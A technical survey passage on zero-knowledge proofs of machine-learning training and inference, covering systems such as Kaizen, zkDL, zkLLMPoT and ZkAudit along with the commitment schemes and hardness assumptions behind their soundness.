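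Training the model normally takes about one second. Generating the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting some preparation that the developer can do before it has the data. Most of the 70 minutes was spent checking the dataset, and the developer can reuse those checks when it trains another model on the same data. The complete proof was under 350 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the dataset.

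Neural networks need many more steps, and a separate proof for each would make the certificate very long. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem with a system called Kaizen. After each step, the developer produces one proof that the new weights follow from the old ones by one gradient step and that the developer has a valid proof for the old ones. The proof for step 1,000 therefore shows that a valid proof exists for step 999, and so on back to the start, so the auditor checks only the last proof. That proof is 1.36 megabytes however long the run was, and the developer does not need to decide the number of steps in advance.

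This *recursion* is difficult because the developer has to turn the auditor's checks into equations and prove those too. Much of that work is checking polynomial commitments, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed commitments that the developer can combine and check together. In their February 2024 preprint, they reported that Kaizen was 43 times as fast as a general-purpose recursive proof. They tested it on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Sun, Bai and colleagues had already proved training steps for networks of that size in *zkDL* (2023).

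According to *Orion's Ascent*, by Hirner, Krieger and colleagues, Kaizen uses the Orion commitment scheme. Orion encodes the values with an error-correcting code, then hashes them in pairs repeatedly until a single hash is left. *Orion's Ascent* gives Orion's assumption as preimage resistance, which means that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Binding also requires collision resistance, as in other hash-based commitments.

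Later systems extended the idea to other kinds of model. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) covers recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and use the same weights for each piece, so the proof has to follow the effect of each weight through the whole text. The proof is 165 kilobytes, and its size does not depend on the number of steps either.

ZKBoost covers XGBoost, a program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Banks often use it to detect fraud. A decision tree sorts records using tests, such as whether a customer's income is above some amount, and training means finding the best test at each branch. Repeating that search inside a proof would take a lot of computation, because the developer would have to move records between branches without revealing where they went.

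Melissaris and colleagues avoid the search by starting from the finished trees. The developer runs every record through each tree, adds up the results from the bottom, and proves that no other question would have done better at any branch. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes these checks if and only if the training program would have produced it. The proof therefore establishes the same relation as one that repeats the training, but takes much less computation.

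For language models, the practical work so far concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A common method, *low-rank adaptation*, trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the developer can commit to them once and use that commitment at every step. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use recursion to combine the proofs for all the steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes. Xia and colleagues tested VeriLoRA, which proves individual steps for larger models.

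| System | What it trains | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | About 70 minutes for the whole run | 27 seconds |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Image network, 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds |
| SUMMER (Li and Fan) | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 seconds per step | 0.02 seconds |
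| Akgül and colleagues | Adapter for a language model | 17–31 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (figures from Xia and colleagues) | Adapters for language models with 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step | 14–31% of the proving time |

These times come from different machines, models and levels of security, so they give only a rough idea of progress. Xia and colleagues list the model size for Akgül and colleagues' system as not reported, which makes its low figure hard to judge. At Kaizen's original speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would have taken more than four years. VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove a training step as to run it, and it covers only adapters. Memory is also a limit. Xia and colleagues proved a step for a 13-billion-weight model on long inputs in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte processor, but the step needed more memory than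 a 40-gigabyte processor has.

### Proving the result instead of the steps

All of these systems prove that the developer followed a procedure. Tan and colleagues argue that this can be the wrong thing to prove, because a developer that chooses its random seed can follow the procedure and still produce a biased model. They instead prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one, a property they call *optimum vicinity*.

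The one-weight example shows how the two statements differ. Its loss, ½(3w − 5)², is lowest when w is 5/3, or about 1.667. The correct new weight, 1.7, is 0.033 away from this optimum, and the false one, 1.8, is 0.133 away. If the auditor accepts any weight within 0.15 of the optimum, both pass. The check does not involve the training steps, because the gradient at any weight w equals 9 × (w − 5/3), and dividing it by 9 gives the distance from the optimum. The statement that Tan and colleagues prove likewise stays the same size however many steps the training took.

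Garg and colleagues had objected to an earlier system that proved only the accuracy of a finished linear model, because real training does not always reach the optimum and some rules apply to the training procedure itself. For example, a developer may have promised to limit the influence of each person's record and add random noise, so that the model reveals little about any individual. A system called VeriDP, which Xia and colleagues also tested, proves that each training step limited this influence and added the noise. Proving that the model is close to an optimum would not show this, or how many operations the run took.

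The method of Tan and colleagues also works only for *convex* problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is equally low. Logistic regression is convex, but training neural networks generally is not, so there is no known best model to measure against. For language models, an auditor who cares about results can ask for a score on chosen text, as in zkLLMPoT, and the work this takes does not depend on the length of the training run.

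### Questions about the data

Many of the claims that matter to regulators and copyright holders are about the training data. ZkAudit verifies such claims in two stages. The developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Later, anyone can propose an audit function F, such as a search for a particular copyrighted work. The developer runs F on the committed data and weights and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. Because both stages use the same commitments, the developer cannot train on one dataset and answer questions about another.

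Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that an audit with ZkAudit can cost as little as $10 in computing for a simple film-recommendation model and $108 for an image classifier. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture but not its weights, and it does not detect data altered to corrupt the model.

The proof of training consists of many separate hashes, commitments and smaller proofs, and a failure in any of them could cause a false claim to be accepted. With a million pieces, the total chance of failure is at most a million times that of one piece, so about 20 extra bits of security for each piece are enough. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues conclude that the bits of security required of each piece must grow in proportion to the number of pieces, which is far stricter than necessary.

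Akgül and colleagues build the data rules into the training proof. Before fine-tuning starts, the developer commits to a manifest that lists the source and licence of the data, how the developer processed it, and quotas for each kind of data. The proof then shows that the batches met the quotas and that the weight updates were correct. The developer can keep secret which examples went into which batch. The proof doesn't check that the manifest's labels are accurate, so a mislabelled document would count towards the wrong quota.

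Sharma's system deals with a dispute in which a bank suspects a firm of training a model on the bank's customer records but cannot show the records to an auditor without a further breach of privacy. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before the training, and the firm publishes a commitment to its training data. The firm then proves each gradient step and shows, for every record it used, whether the record is in the bank's set. On a dataset of credit-card customers, proving a step took up to about 3 seconds, and each membership check added 4.5 milliseconds.

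In this system, the firm commits to its data twice, column by column for the training proof and row by row for the membership checks. Nothing in the protocol proves that the two commitments contain the same data. Sharma acknowledges this important gap and has to assume that they do. That assumption depends on the firm's honesty, and the hardness of the problems behind the two commitments gives the auditor no reason to believe it.

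## Discrete-logarithm and pairing assumptions in training proofs

The auditor relies on a hardness assumption when the developer opens a commitment. If a developer could open one commitment to two sets of weights, it could prove a claim about the first set and release the second, and every check would pass. In many proofs of training, the only obstacle to this is the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms (entry 14 of the catalogue) or of solving a related problem in groups with pairings.

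### Pedersen commitments

Torben Pedersen published a simple commitment scheme of this kind in 1991. The parties agree on two elements of a group, g and h. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random number r and publishes

C = gᵐ × hʳ.

The developer opens it by revealing m and r, as with a hash-based commitment.

In the small group from the earlier example, the powers of 2 modulo 23, we can set g = 2 and h = 3. If m is 4 and r is 2, then C is 2⁴ × 3² = 144, which leaves remainder 6. If the developer knows that 3 is 2⁸ (256 leaves remainder 3), it can write C as a power of 2 with exponent 4 + 8 × 2 = 20. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so any m and r give the same C if m + 8r differs from 20 by a multiple of 11. One such pair is m = 7 and r = 3, since 7 + 8 × 3 = 31, so the developer can open its commitment to 4 as a commitment to 7.

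Anyone who sees both openings can compute x from them. If 4 + 2x and 7 + 3x differ by a multiple of 11, x must be 8, which is the discrete logarithm of 3. A program that opens commitments in two ways can therefore be used to compute a discrete logarithm, so the guarantee against cheating holds under the assumption that nobody can compute the logarithm of h.

Hiding needs no assumption. For each of the eleven possible values of m, exactly one r gives C = 6. For example, r is 8 for m = 0, 1 for m = 1, and 5 for m = 2. Because the developer picked r at random, an auditor who sees the 6 learns nothing about m, even with unlimited computing power and the knowledge that 3 is 2⁸. If someone learned to compute discrete logarithms, for instance by running Shor's algorithm on a large quantum computer, the values in old Pedersen commitments would stay secret, but developers could open those commitments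 to any value.

The parties have to choose h so that nobody knows its logarithm. They can do this publicly by hashing an agreed phrase to group elements.

### Committing to a whole model

A developer with a billion weights does not want to publish a billion commitments. The scheme extends to a list of numbers m₁, …, mₖ by using a separate group element for each:

C = g₁^m₁ × … × gₖ^mₖ × hʳ.

Opening the same commitment to two different lists would reveal a relation between the group elements. Finding such a relation is a form of the representation problem, which is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. Vercauteren and colleagues left the field for uses blank in their entry on this problem.

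Hyrax, a 2018 proof system by Riad Wahby and colleagues, arranges the numbers in a square table and makes one such commitment per row. A million weights then need about a thousand commitments. The auditor can combine the row commitments without opening them, because the product of two Pedersen commitments is a commitment to the sum of the committed values. In the small group, the commitment to 4 with r = 2 is 6, and the commitment to 2 with r = 1 is 12. Their product, 72, leaves remainder 3, which is also the commitment to 6 with r = 3.

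Liang and colleagues point out that rounded weights take few different values, so without the random factor hʳ, an auditor could realistically guess a row of them and confirm the guess.

### What zkLLMPoT proves

Liang and colleagues use these commitments in zkLLMPoT, which certifies how well a finished language model performs on text that the auditor picks. The model's architecture is public, and the audit runs in this order:

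1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the range of values it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and commits to the result and the intermediate values.
5. The developer proves that the result follows from the committed weights and the auditor's texts.

The developer must commit to the weights before seeing the texts, so it cannot adjust the model to the test. The developer could still train on likely test material in advance, so the auditor needs texts that it could not have predicted.

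Despite its name, zkLLMPoT does not produce a proof of training in the sense used so far, because its relation contains no dataset, gradients or update rule. A developer could pass with a model trained on stolen records or copied from a competitor, and the auditor would learn nothing about the number of operations in the run. Liang and colleagues state that the certificate does not guarantee a model's safety or provenance. The proof also concerns a copy of the weights rounded to whole-number units, which differs slightly from the model customers would normally use.

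Still, the proof can show that training had some effect by comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint that the developer also committed to. In one published case cited by Liang and colleagues, further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a change far larger than the rounding errors. The auditor can also ask for the difference in loss between two groups of examples to check fairness, or for the loss on a single passage. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised the passage, but a high loss does not show that the passage was missing from the training data.

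### Checking a long sum with a few questions

Running a language model consists largely of adding up long lists of products. zkLLMPoT checks these sums with the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992.

Suppose the developer has committed to four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 5, and claims that they add up to 13. It first writes them as values of a formula,

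T(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y + 3xy,

which gives 3 at (0, 0), 1 at (0, 1), 4 at (1, 0) and 5 at (1, 1). The protocol then removes one variable at a time:

- The developer adds T(x, 0) and T(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 5x. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 9, add up to 13.
- The auditor picks a random number for x, say 7. The value of 4 + 5x is then 39.
- The developer sends T(7, y), which is 10 + 19y. The auditor checks that 10 and 29 add up to 39.
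- The auditor picks a random number for y, say 5. The value of 10 + 19y is then 105.

The auditor now only has to confirm that T(7, 5) is 105. The developer shows this by opening its commitment to T at that one point.

To claim a sum of 14, the developer would have to start with a different line, such as 4 + 6x. Two different lines share at most one point, in this case x = 0. Unless the auditor picks that point, the developer has to defend another false value in the next round. This continues until the last value conflicts with the commitment. In zkLLMPoT the auditor chooses from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so picking the shared point is extremely unlikely. The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the table. The largest table has 2²³ entries, about 8.4 million, and needs 23 rounds.

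The messages in this example would reveal something about the four numbers, so Liang and colleagues have the developer mask the messages with random values. Some steps of the model, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. For these, the developer shows that each step's inputs and outputs match entries in public tables. The auditor builds the tables itself, because a developer that supplied them could change the function.

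### Reading the soundness bound

The audit works backwards through the model from the claimed loss. Each check turns a claim about a layer's output into claims about its input and weights. If the claimed loss is false, then either some check wrongly passes or at least one of the new claims is also false. The auditor can test claims about its own texts directly. Unless a check wrongly passes, a false loss that goes undetected must therefore lead to a false claim about something the developer committed to. To have that claim accepted, the developer must either get a false claim past the opening procedure or open the commitment to a second value.

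Liang and colleagues turn this argument into an upper limit on ε, the probability that the auditor accepts a false result:

ε ≤ (sum of the check errors) + (opening errors) + Adv(t)

The last term is the *advantage* of an attacker with running time t, meaning its chance of computing the discrete logarithm.

| Term | How the developer would get away with it | Size | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
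| Check errors | The auditor's random numbers happen to suit the false claim | Below 2⁻²⁰⁹ | Calculated |
| Opening errors | A false opening passes the opening procedure | At most 2⁻¹²⁸ | Assumed |
| Adv(t) | The developer opens a commitment to a second value | About 2⁻¹²⁸ | Assumed |

The formulas in zkLLMPoT have degree at most 4, so two different ones can agree at up to four points. Over the 23 rounds of a check, a cheating developer therefore has at most 92 chances in about 2²⁵⁵ of passing. The table lookups are weaker, with an error just under 2⁻²²⁰. The models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights need between 1,166 and 1,926 checks each, and all the errors add up to less than 2⁻²⁰⁹. This part of the bound holds against unlimited computing power, and larger models would barely change it because a table a thousand times as long needs only ten more rounds.

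The other two terms add up to 2⁻¹²⁷, which Liang and colleagues report as about 127 bits of security. That figure comes almost entirely from their assumptions about commitments and discrete logarithms. It also leaves out the running time t. An attacker who can perform about 2¹²⁸ group operations should expect to find the logarithm, so a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ can only apply to someone with much less computing power. The 127 bits make more sense as an estimate of the work needed to cheat. For comparison, 2¹²⁸ is about 34 trillion times the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

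The bound also assumes a live audit, in which the auditor picks the random numbers. Liang and colleagues want later users to be able to check the same certificate. That would require the Fiat–Shamir transform, and the bound has no term for it.

### How long the proofs take

Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using one A100 graphics processor and a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes.

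Liang and colleagues estimated these times without running complete proofs. They measured each operation separately on synthetic data of the right dimensions, then added up the results, weighted by how often each model uses the operation. They interpolated some of the figures from measurements at other sizes. A full audit could take longer. When other users shared the processor, the same work took up to 70 times as long.

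The developer also has to commit to the weights once, and can reuse the commitment in later audits. This took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. The rate was 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, so a model with 405 billion weights would need 14 to 16 hours on one such processor at that rate, which is little computation compared with training it.

### Proving the training steps with the same commitments

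zkDL, the 2023 system by Sun and colleagues, proves much more about training. Its relation includes the gradients and weight updates as well as the predictions. It uses Pedersen commitments in the Hyrax layout, so its security also depends on discrete logarithms and it needs no trusted setup. Even the group is the same as in zkLLMPoT, an elliptic curve called BLS12-381.

The main difficulty was ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, because no simple formula of additions and multiplications does this. In zkDL, the developer commits to the binary digits of each number that goes into a ReLU, including a digit for its sign. The developer then proves that the digits make up the right number, that the output is zero whenever the sign is negative, and that each digit d satisfies d × (d − 1) = 0, which means it is 0 or 1. The same sign digit determines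 whether the gradient passes back through the ReLU.

Because these commitments fix the values on both sides of every ReLU, the developer does not have to prove the layers in order. It can stack the tables from many layers and training steps and prove them all together. Sun and colleagues tested this on a network with 10 million weights, using batches of 64 images:

| Training steps proved together | Proving time per step | Commitments per step | Checking time per step |
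|---|---|---|---|
| One, layer by layer | 49 seconds | 750 kilobytes | 46 seconds |
| One, with layers combined | 6.2 seconds | 270 kilobytes | 6.3 seconds |
| 16 | 0.84 seconds | 61 kilobytes | 0.84 seconds |
| 1,024 | 0.86 seconds | 8.7 kilobytes | 0.19 seconds |

The commitments shrink because the data is laid out in a square, so the number of rows grows with the square root of the amount of data. Combining 1,024 steps should therefore reduce the commitments per step by a factor of 32, and the measured factor is 31. However, the developer has to keep a checkpoint for each of the combined steps. For a model with 405 billion weights, 1,024 checkpoints would fill about 830 terabytes.

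Sun and colleagues prove that a false computation passes with "negligible" probability, meaning that designers can make that probability as small as they like by choosing a large enough group, provided that discrete logarithms stay hard. They do not calculate a numerical bound like the one for zkLLMPoT.

### KZG commitments and the setup secret

In 2010, Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published a polynomial commitment scheme, now called KZG, in which each commitment is a single group element however long the polynomial is. On the BLS12-381 curve, a commitment is 48 bytes. By contrast, the Hyrax layout would need about 1.5 megabytes of commitments for a table of a billion numbers.

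KZG uses a *pairing*, a map e that combines two group elements so that

e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)^(ab).

A pairing lets anyone check a product of two hidden exponents. Its two inputs usually come from different groups, which the notation here ignores. The polynomial commitment scheme's trusted setup publishes gᵃ, g^(a²) and so on up to g^(aˡ), where a is the secret number. To commit to a polynomial f, the developer combines these elements into C = g^f(a), without knowing a.

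Suppose f(X) = X² + 1 and the developer wants to show that f(3) = 10. Subtracting 10 leaves X² − 9, which equals (X − 3)(X + 3). The developer sends the proof π = g^(a + 3), which it can compute from the published elements, and the auditor checks that

e(C × g⁻¹⁰, g) = e(π, g^(a − 3)).

If a were 5, the left exponent would be 26 − 10 = 16, and the right exponent would be 8 × 2 = 16.

To claim that f(3) = 11, the developer would have to divide X² − 10 by X − 3. The result is X + 3 with a remainder of −1, so a passing proof would have to include g^(1/(a − 3)). Computing such an element from the published powers is the l-Strong Diffie–Hellman problem, entry 29, with w = −3. Sharma gives the general argument that anyone who can open a KZG commitment to two values at the same point can solve this problem.

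An auditor who relies on KZG therefore assumes more than one who relies on Pedersen commitments, because the problem in entry 29 might be easier than computing discrete logarithms. The catalogue lists no better way to solve it than computing the logarithm. However, Jung Hee Cheon showed in 2006 that the extra published powers can make the secret easier to find, which reduces security by some bits when there are many powers. Short proofs built on KZG often need a knowledge assumption as well.

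The auditor also has to trust that nobody kept the secret value a. A developer that knew a could compute 1/(a − 3) directly and forge a proof of any value for any polynomial it had committed to, even though the mathematical problem would remain as hard as ever for everyone else. Forged proofs would pass the same check as honest ones, so an auditor who learned of a leak could rely on certificates made with those parameters only if it was sure they were older than the leak.

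Pedersen commitments avoid this risk because their group elements have no special pattern, so the parties can generate them without anyone knowing a secret. The elements in a KZG setup have to be successive powers of the same number, so many people usually create them jointly, as they did for the setup that ZkAudit uses. The setup can also be large, since committing to a billion numbers takes about a billion published elements, or 48 gigabytes.

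### Sharma's proof for a bank's records

In Sharma's system for the dispute between a bank and a firm, the training proof depends on a pairing assumption (entry 29 of the catalogue), and the bank's membership proofs depend on a discrete-logarithm assumption. For the training proof, the firm makes a KZG commitment to each column of its data, such as every customer's credit limit. It also makes a KZG commitment to each customer's record and uses the 48 bytes of that commitment as the record's label. The bank computes labels for its own records in the same way and stores them in a tree of Pedersen commitments, which lets it prove whether a label is in its set without revealing the others.

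The bank and the firm must get the same label for the same record, so the record commitments contain no random number. They are binding but not hiding, so someone who guesses a customer's details can compute the label and check whether it appears on the firm's public list. Sharma considers this a concern for data with few possible values and suggests adding randomness. But if the bank and the firm chose different random numbers, their labels would not match. The labels also match only when the records are identical, so a firm that changed one figure in each stolen record would avoid detection.

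The flaw that Sharma repaired was a missing check on the prediction errors in the training proof. The firm commits to one error per record and proves that each gradient is the sum of those errors multiplied by the values in a column. A soundness bound would not have revealed the missing check, because it only adds up the ways existing checks can fail.

In the repaired version, the firm also opens its commitments at a random point chosen after it has fixed the list of errors. The auditor checks that the value for the errors equals the weighted sum of the values for the columns, minus the value for the correct answers. If any entry in the list of errors is wrong, the two sides differ at almost every point. With 256 records, the chance that the auditor misses a wrong entry is at most about 8 in 2²⁵⁵. For the credit-card data, which has 23 columns besides the correct answers, the repair adds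 25 openings per training step.

The trusted setup limited the experiments to 256 of the dataset's 30,000 records, because the column commitments need one published element for each record and Sharma generated 256 elements. Sharma estimates that proving a step on the full dataset would take about 6 minutes, and a run of 100 steps about 10 hours. The prototype derives its setup secrets from fixed strings in the program, so anyone who has the code can recompute them and forge proofs.

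## Hash-function assumptions in training proofs

A developer can avoid discrete logarithms and pairings by building the whole proof from a hash function. Such a proof has no setup secret that could leak, and a fast method for discrete logarithms would not affect it. But these proofs are longer, and their designers have often relied on an unproved claim about error-correcting codes that the catalogue does not list.

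### Merkle trees

Suppose a developer trains on eight batches of data, D₁ to D₈, and wants one short commitment that it can later open one batch at a time. Ralph Merkle described a way to do this in 1979. The developer hashes each batch to get h₁ to h₈. It then hashes neighbouring pairs to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, hashes those in pairs to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashes these two together to get the root, which is the commitment.

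To open batch 5, the developer sends D₅ and a path of three hashes: h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The auditor computes

h₅ = H(D₅)

h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆)

h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

and compares the last value with the published root. The other seven batches stay secret, provided that the developer adds a random number to each batch before hashing it, as in other hash-based commitments.

Doubling the number of batches adds one hash to the path. A dataset of 2³⁰ records, about 1.07 billion, needs a path of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The root is still 32 bytes, while a list of all the record hashes would take up about 34 gigabytes.

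### What collision resistance guarantees

If a developer could open the same root to two versions of batch 5, the two hash calculations would start from different data and end at the same root, so at some step two different inputs must have given the same output. That is a collision, so the tree is binding as long as nobody can find one. The same argument works for any position and any number of records.

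Vercauteren and colleagues define collision resistance in entry 9 for a function picked at random from a large family. The definition does not fit a fixed function such as SHA-256, which developers use in practice, because there is always a program that prints one of its collisions, even if nobody knows how to write it. They list two main uses: signing the hash of a long message instead of the message itself, and detecting changes to a file.

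A 256-bit hash gives only about 128 bits of security against collisions because an attacker can compare every output with every other. For the same reason, a group of 23 people more likely than not includes two who share a birthday, since the group contains 253 pairs. An attacker who computes 2¹²⁸ hashes has about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, each of which matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a collision becomes likely after around 2¹²⁸ hashes. This estimate assumes ordinary computers and no method better than plain search. Finding an input that gives one particular output would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

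Collision resistance is also enough for short arguments. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to prove any NP statement, including the training relation, with messages that grow far more slowly than the computation, if the verifier takes part in a live exchange. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) needs only a one-way function for some computations. But its method does not allow a hidden input, which a proof of training has. Its messages also grow in proportion to the memory that the computation uses, and training must keep at least the weights in memory. The new method therefore does not replace Kilian's for proofs of training.

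### Checking a computation at random positions

A Merkle tree commits the prover to a record of a training run but does not prove that the record is correct. If one step in a million is false, an auditor who opens a hundred random steps will almost certainly miss it. Hash-based proof systems therefore encode the record as polynomials before committing to it, which spreads any error over nearly all the positions the auditor might check.

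As a toy example, suppose that each training step doubles a weight and that the run starts at 1, so the record is 1, 2, 4. The developer finds the polynomial that takes these values at x = 0, 1 and 2:

T(x) = 1 + x/2 + x²/2.

The update rule requires T(x + 1) − 2T(x) to be 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. Here the expression equals −x(x − 1)/2, so dividing it by x(x − 1) gives a polynomial Q, the constant −½. If the developer had recorded 1, 2, 5 instead, T would be 1 + x² and the expression would be x(2 − x). Dividing that by x(x − 1) does not give a polynomial.

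The proof then runs as follows:

1. The developer computes T and Q at many more points than the record has steps, and publishes Merkle roots of the values.
2. The auditor picks random points.
3. The developer opens the values at those points, with their paths.
4. The auditor checks that T(x + 1) − 2T(x) = x(x − 1) × Q(x) at each one.
5. The auditor tests whether the committed values lie on polynomials of low degree, or close to them.

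Real systems calculate modulo a prime and mix in random values, so that the opened points reveal nothing about the record.

Without the test in step 5, a developer with the false record could commit to the value of (2 − x)/(x − 1) at each point and call it Q, and every equation in step 4 would hold. The test is meant to detect that these values do not lie on a low-degree polynomial.

Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published the most common test, FRI, in 2018. It repeatedly halves the number of coefficients. Take

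f(x) = 3 + 2x + 5x² + x³ = (3 + 5x²) + x × (2 + x²).

The auditor picks a random number z, say 4. The developer writes y for x² and adds the first bracket to z times the second:

(3 + 5y) + 4 × (2 + y) = 11 + 9y.

This polynomial has two coefficients instead of four, and the developer commits to its values in another Merkle tree. The auditor can check any of these values against two values from the previous tree. For y = 4, those two are f(2) = 35 and f(−2) = 11. Their average, 23, is the value of the first bracket. Half their difference is 12, and dividing that by 2 gives 6, the value of the second bracket. The new polynomial should therefore equal 23 + 4 × 6 = 47 at y = 4, and it does, since 11 + 9 × 4 = 47.

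Thirty halvings reduce a polynomial with a billion coefficients to a single number, which the developer sends openly. If the original values are far from every low-degree polynomial, the developer has to commit to false values at some step, and the auditor will probably find one if it checks enough random positions.

### Training in a virtual machine

Writing the equations for a training program by hand is slow, and it is easy to leave one out, as happened in the verifier that Sharma repaired. With a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, the developer instead proves that a simulated processor ran the program correctly. The developer writes an ordinary program, translates it into the processor's instructions and runs it. This produces a record with a row for each instruction executed, showing the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal stores) at that step. The developer turns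 the record's columns into polynomials, and a fixed set of equations requires each row to follow from the one before.

The equations describe the processor, so they are the same for every program and specialists can check them once. But this approach is slow, because even a simple operation in the training program can take several instructions, each with its own row. The architecture proposed for proving frontier training runs would use such a machine, with extra instructions for the number formats of graphics processors.

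Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine-Learning*, used the RISC Zero virtual machine to prove the training of a linear regression. The model, trained on 50,000 synthetic records, predicts a patient's insurance bill from their age, with random noise added to protect individuals. On a laptop with a graphics processor, proving took 6 minutes with fixed-point numbers and 14 minutes with floating-point numbers. Without the graphics processor, it took 26 minutes. Checking the proof took 0.17 seconds.

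The graphics processor had room for only 1,400 records at a time, so these times are not for one regression on all 50,000. The developer would instead produce 36 separate proofs, each for a model trained on its own part of the data. The verifier then averages the models' slopes and intercepts, which generally gives a slightly different line from a single regression on all the records.

Ray and El Jazmi also saved time by embedding the dataset in the program, which took about 640 processor cycles, compared with about 232 million for loading it through the machine's input channel. But the verifier prepares the program, so it must already have the data. This suits their intended customer, who sends data to a company with more powerful hardware. A developer that wants to hide its dataset from an auditor would have to supply the data as hidden input and prove that it matches a commitment, which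 adds computation.

Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, extended the method to back-propagation, which calculates a neural network's gradient layer by layer from output to input. They wrote the program in Rust without any machine-learning library, used fixed-point numbers, and ran it in a secure virtual machine. The proof reveals nothing about the training data. Proving time grows in proportion to the length of the computation, while checking time grows with its logarithm. The abstract gives no model size or time in seconds, so these growth rates do not show how large a network the method can handle.

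Ray and El Jazmi claim that the back-propagation system is secure against quantum computers because it relies on "no weak cryptographic primitives". Their regression paper specifies that the proof needs error-correcting codes and a secure hash function, which they treat as a random oracle. Treating the hash function as a random oracle is a stronger assumption than collision resistance, and they need it because their proofs work without a live verifier. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes STARKs, the family of proofs both systems belong to, as relying cryptographically only on collision-resistant hash functions.

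Ray (2024), in *Computational Analysis of Plausibly Post-Quantum-Secure Recursive Arguments of Knowledge*, explains that "post-quantum secure" means "plausibly" so, because nobody has proved that a quantum computer could not break these systems. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) also uses "plausibly" for this reason.

### How many positions the auditor must test

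The number of positions the auditor should test depends on the error-correcting code, not on the security of the hash function. Most of these systems use a Reed–Solomon code. Suppose a polynomial has k coefficients and the developer commits to its values at n points. The list of n values is a *codeword*, and the code's rate, ρ, is k/n. A dishonest list differs from every codeword in at least a fraction δ of its positions. If each random position exposes the developer with probability δ, the developer passes s tests with probability (1 − δ)ˢ.

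A larger δ therefore means fewer tests, but δ has a limit. For any k values, there is a polynomial with k coefficients that fits them, so every list agrees with some codeword in at least k positions. This means no list can differ from every codeword in more than a fraction 1 − ρ of its positions. Coding theorists call this limit *capacity*.

To save work, the auditor tests a random combination f + z × g of two lists, as FRI does with the two brackets, instead of testing each list separately. A dishonest developer would benefit if f and g were far from every codeword but their combination was close to one. The *proximity gap*, which Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025) describe in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, prevents this. It means that if enough combinations are close to codewords, then f and g are close too. By 2025, mathematicians had proved this for distances up to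 1 − √ρ, the *Johnson radius*, as Goyal and Guruswami (2025) note in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*.

In 2020, Ben-Sasson and four co-authors conjectured that a strong form of the property, *correlated agreement*, holds up to capacity. Correlated agreement also requires f and g to match their codewords in the same positions. Designers of other systems made similar conjectures, including one that only a few codewords can lie that close to any given list.

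The table below compares the bounds for a rate of ¼ and a target of 128 bits. The last column assumes a polynomial with a billion coefficients, where each tested position needs about 500 hashes, or 16 kilobytes, across all the trees. These estimates are simplified, since real systems share hashes between paths and combine several halvings.

| Distance that the security argument covers | δ | Positions to test | Size of the paths |
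|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − ρ)/2, where at most one codeword is close | 0.375 | 189 | About 3 megabytes |
| 1 − √ρ, the Johnson radius | 0.5 | 128 | About 2 megabytes |
| 1 − ρ, capacity (conjectured) | 0.75 | Just over 64 | About 1 megabyte |

A designer who trusted the conjecture could make proofs about half as long as one who used only the Johnson bound.

In *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (November 2025), Crites and Stewart disproved the correlated-agreement conjecture and a stronger version behind the WHIR system. They also pointed out that existing results already ruled out the conjecture about nearby codewords, and they proposed weaker replacements for all three.

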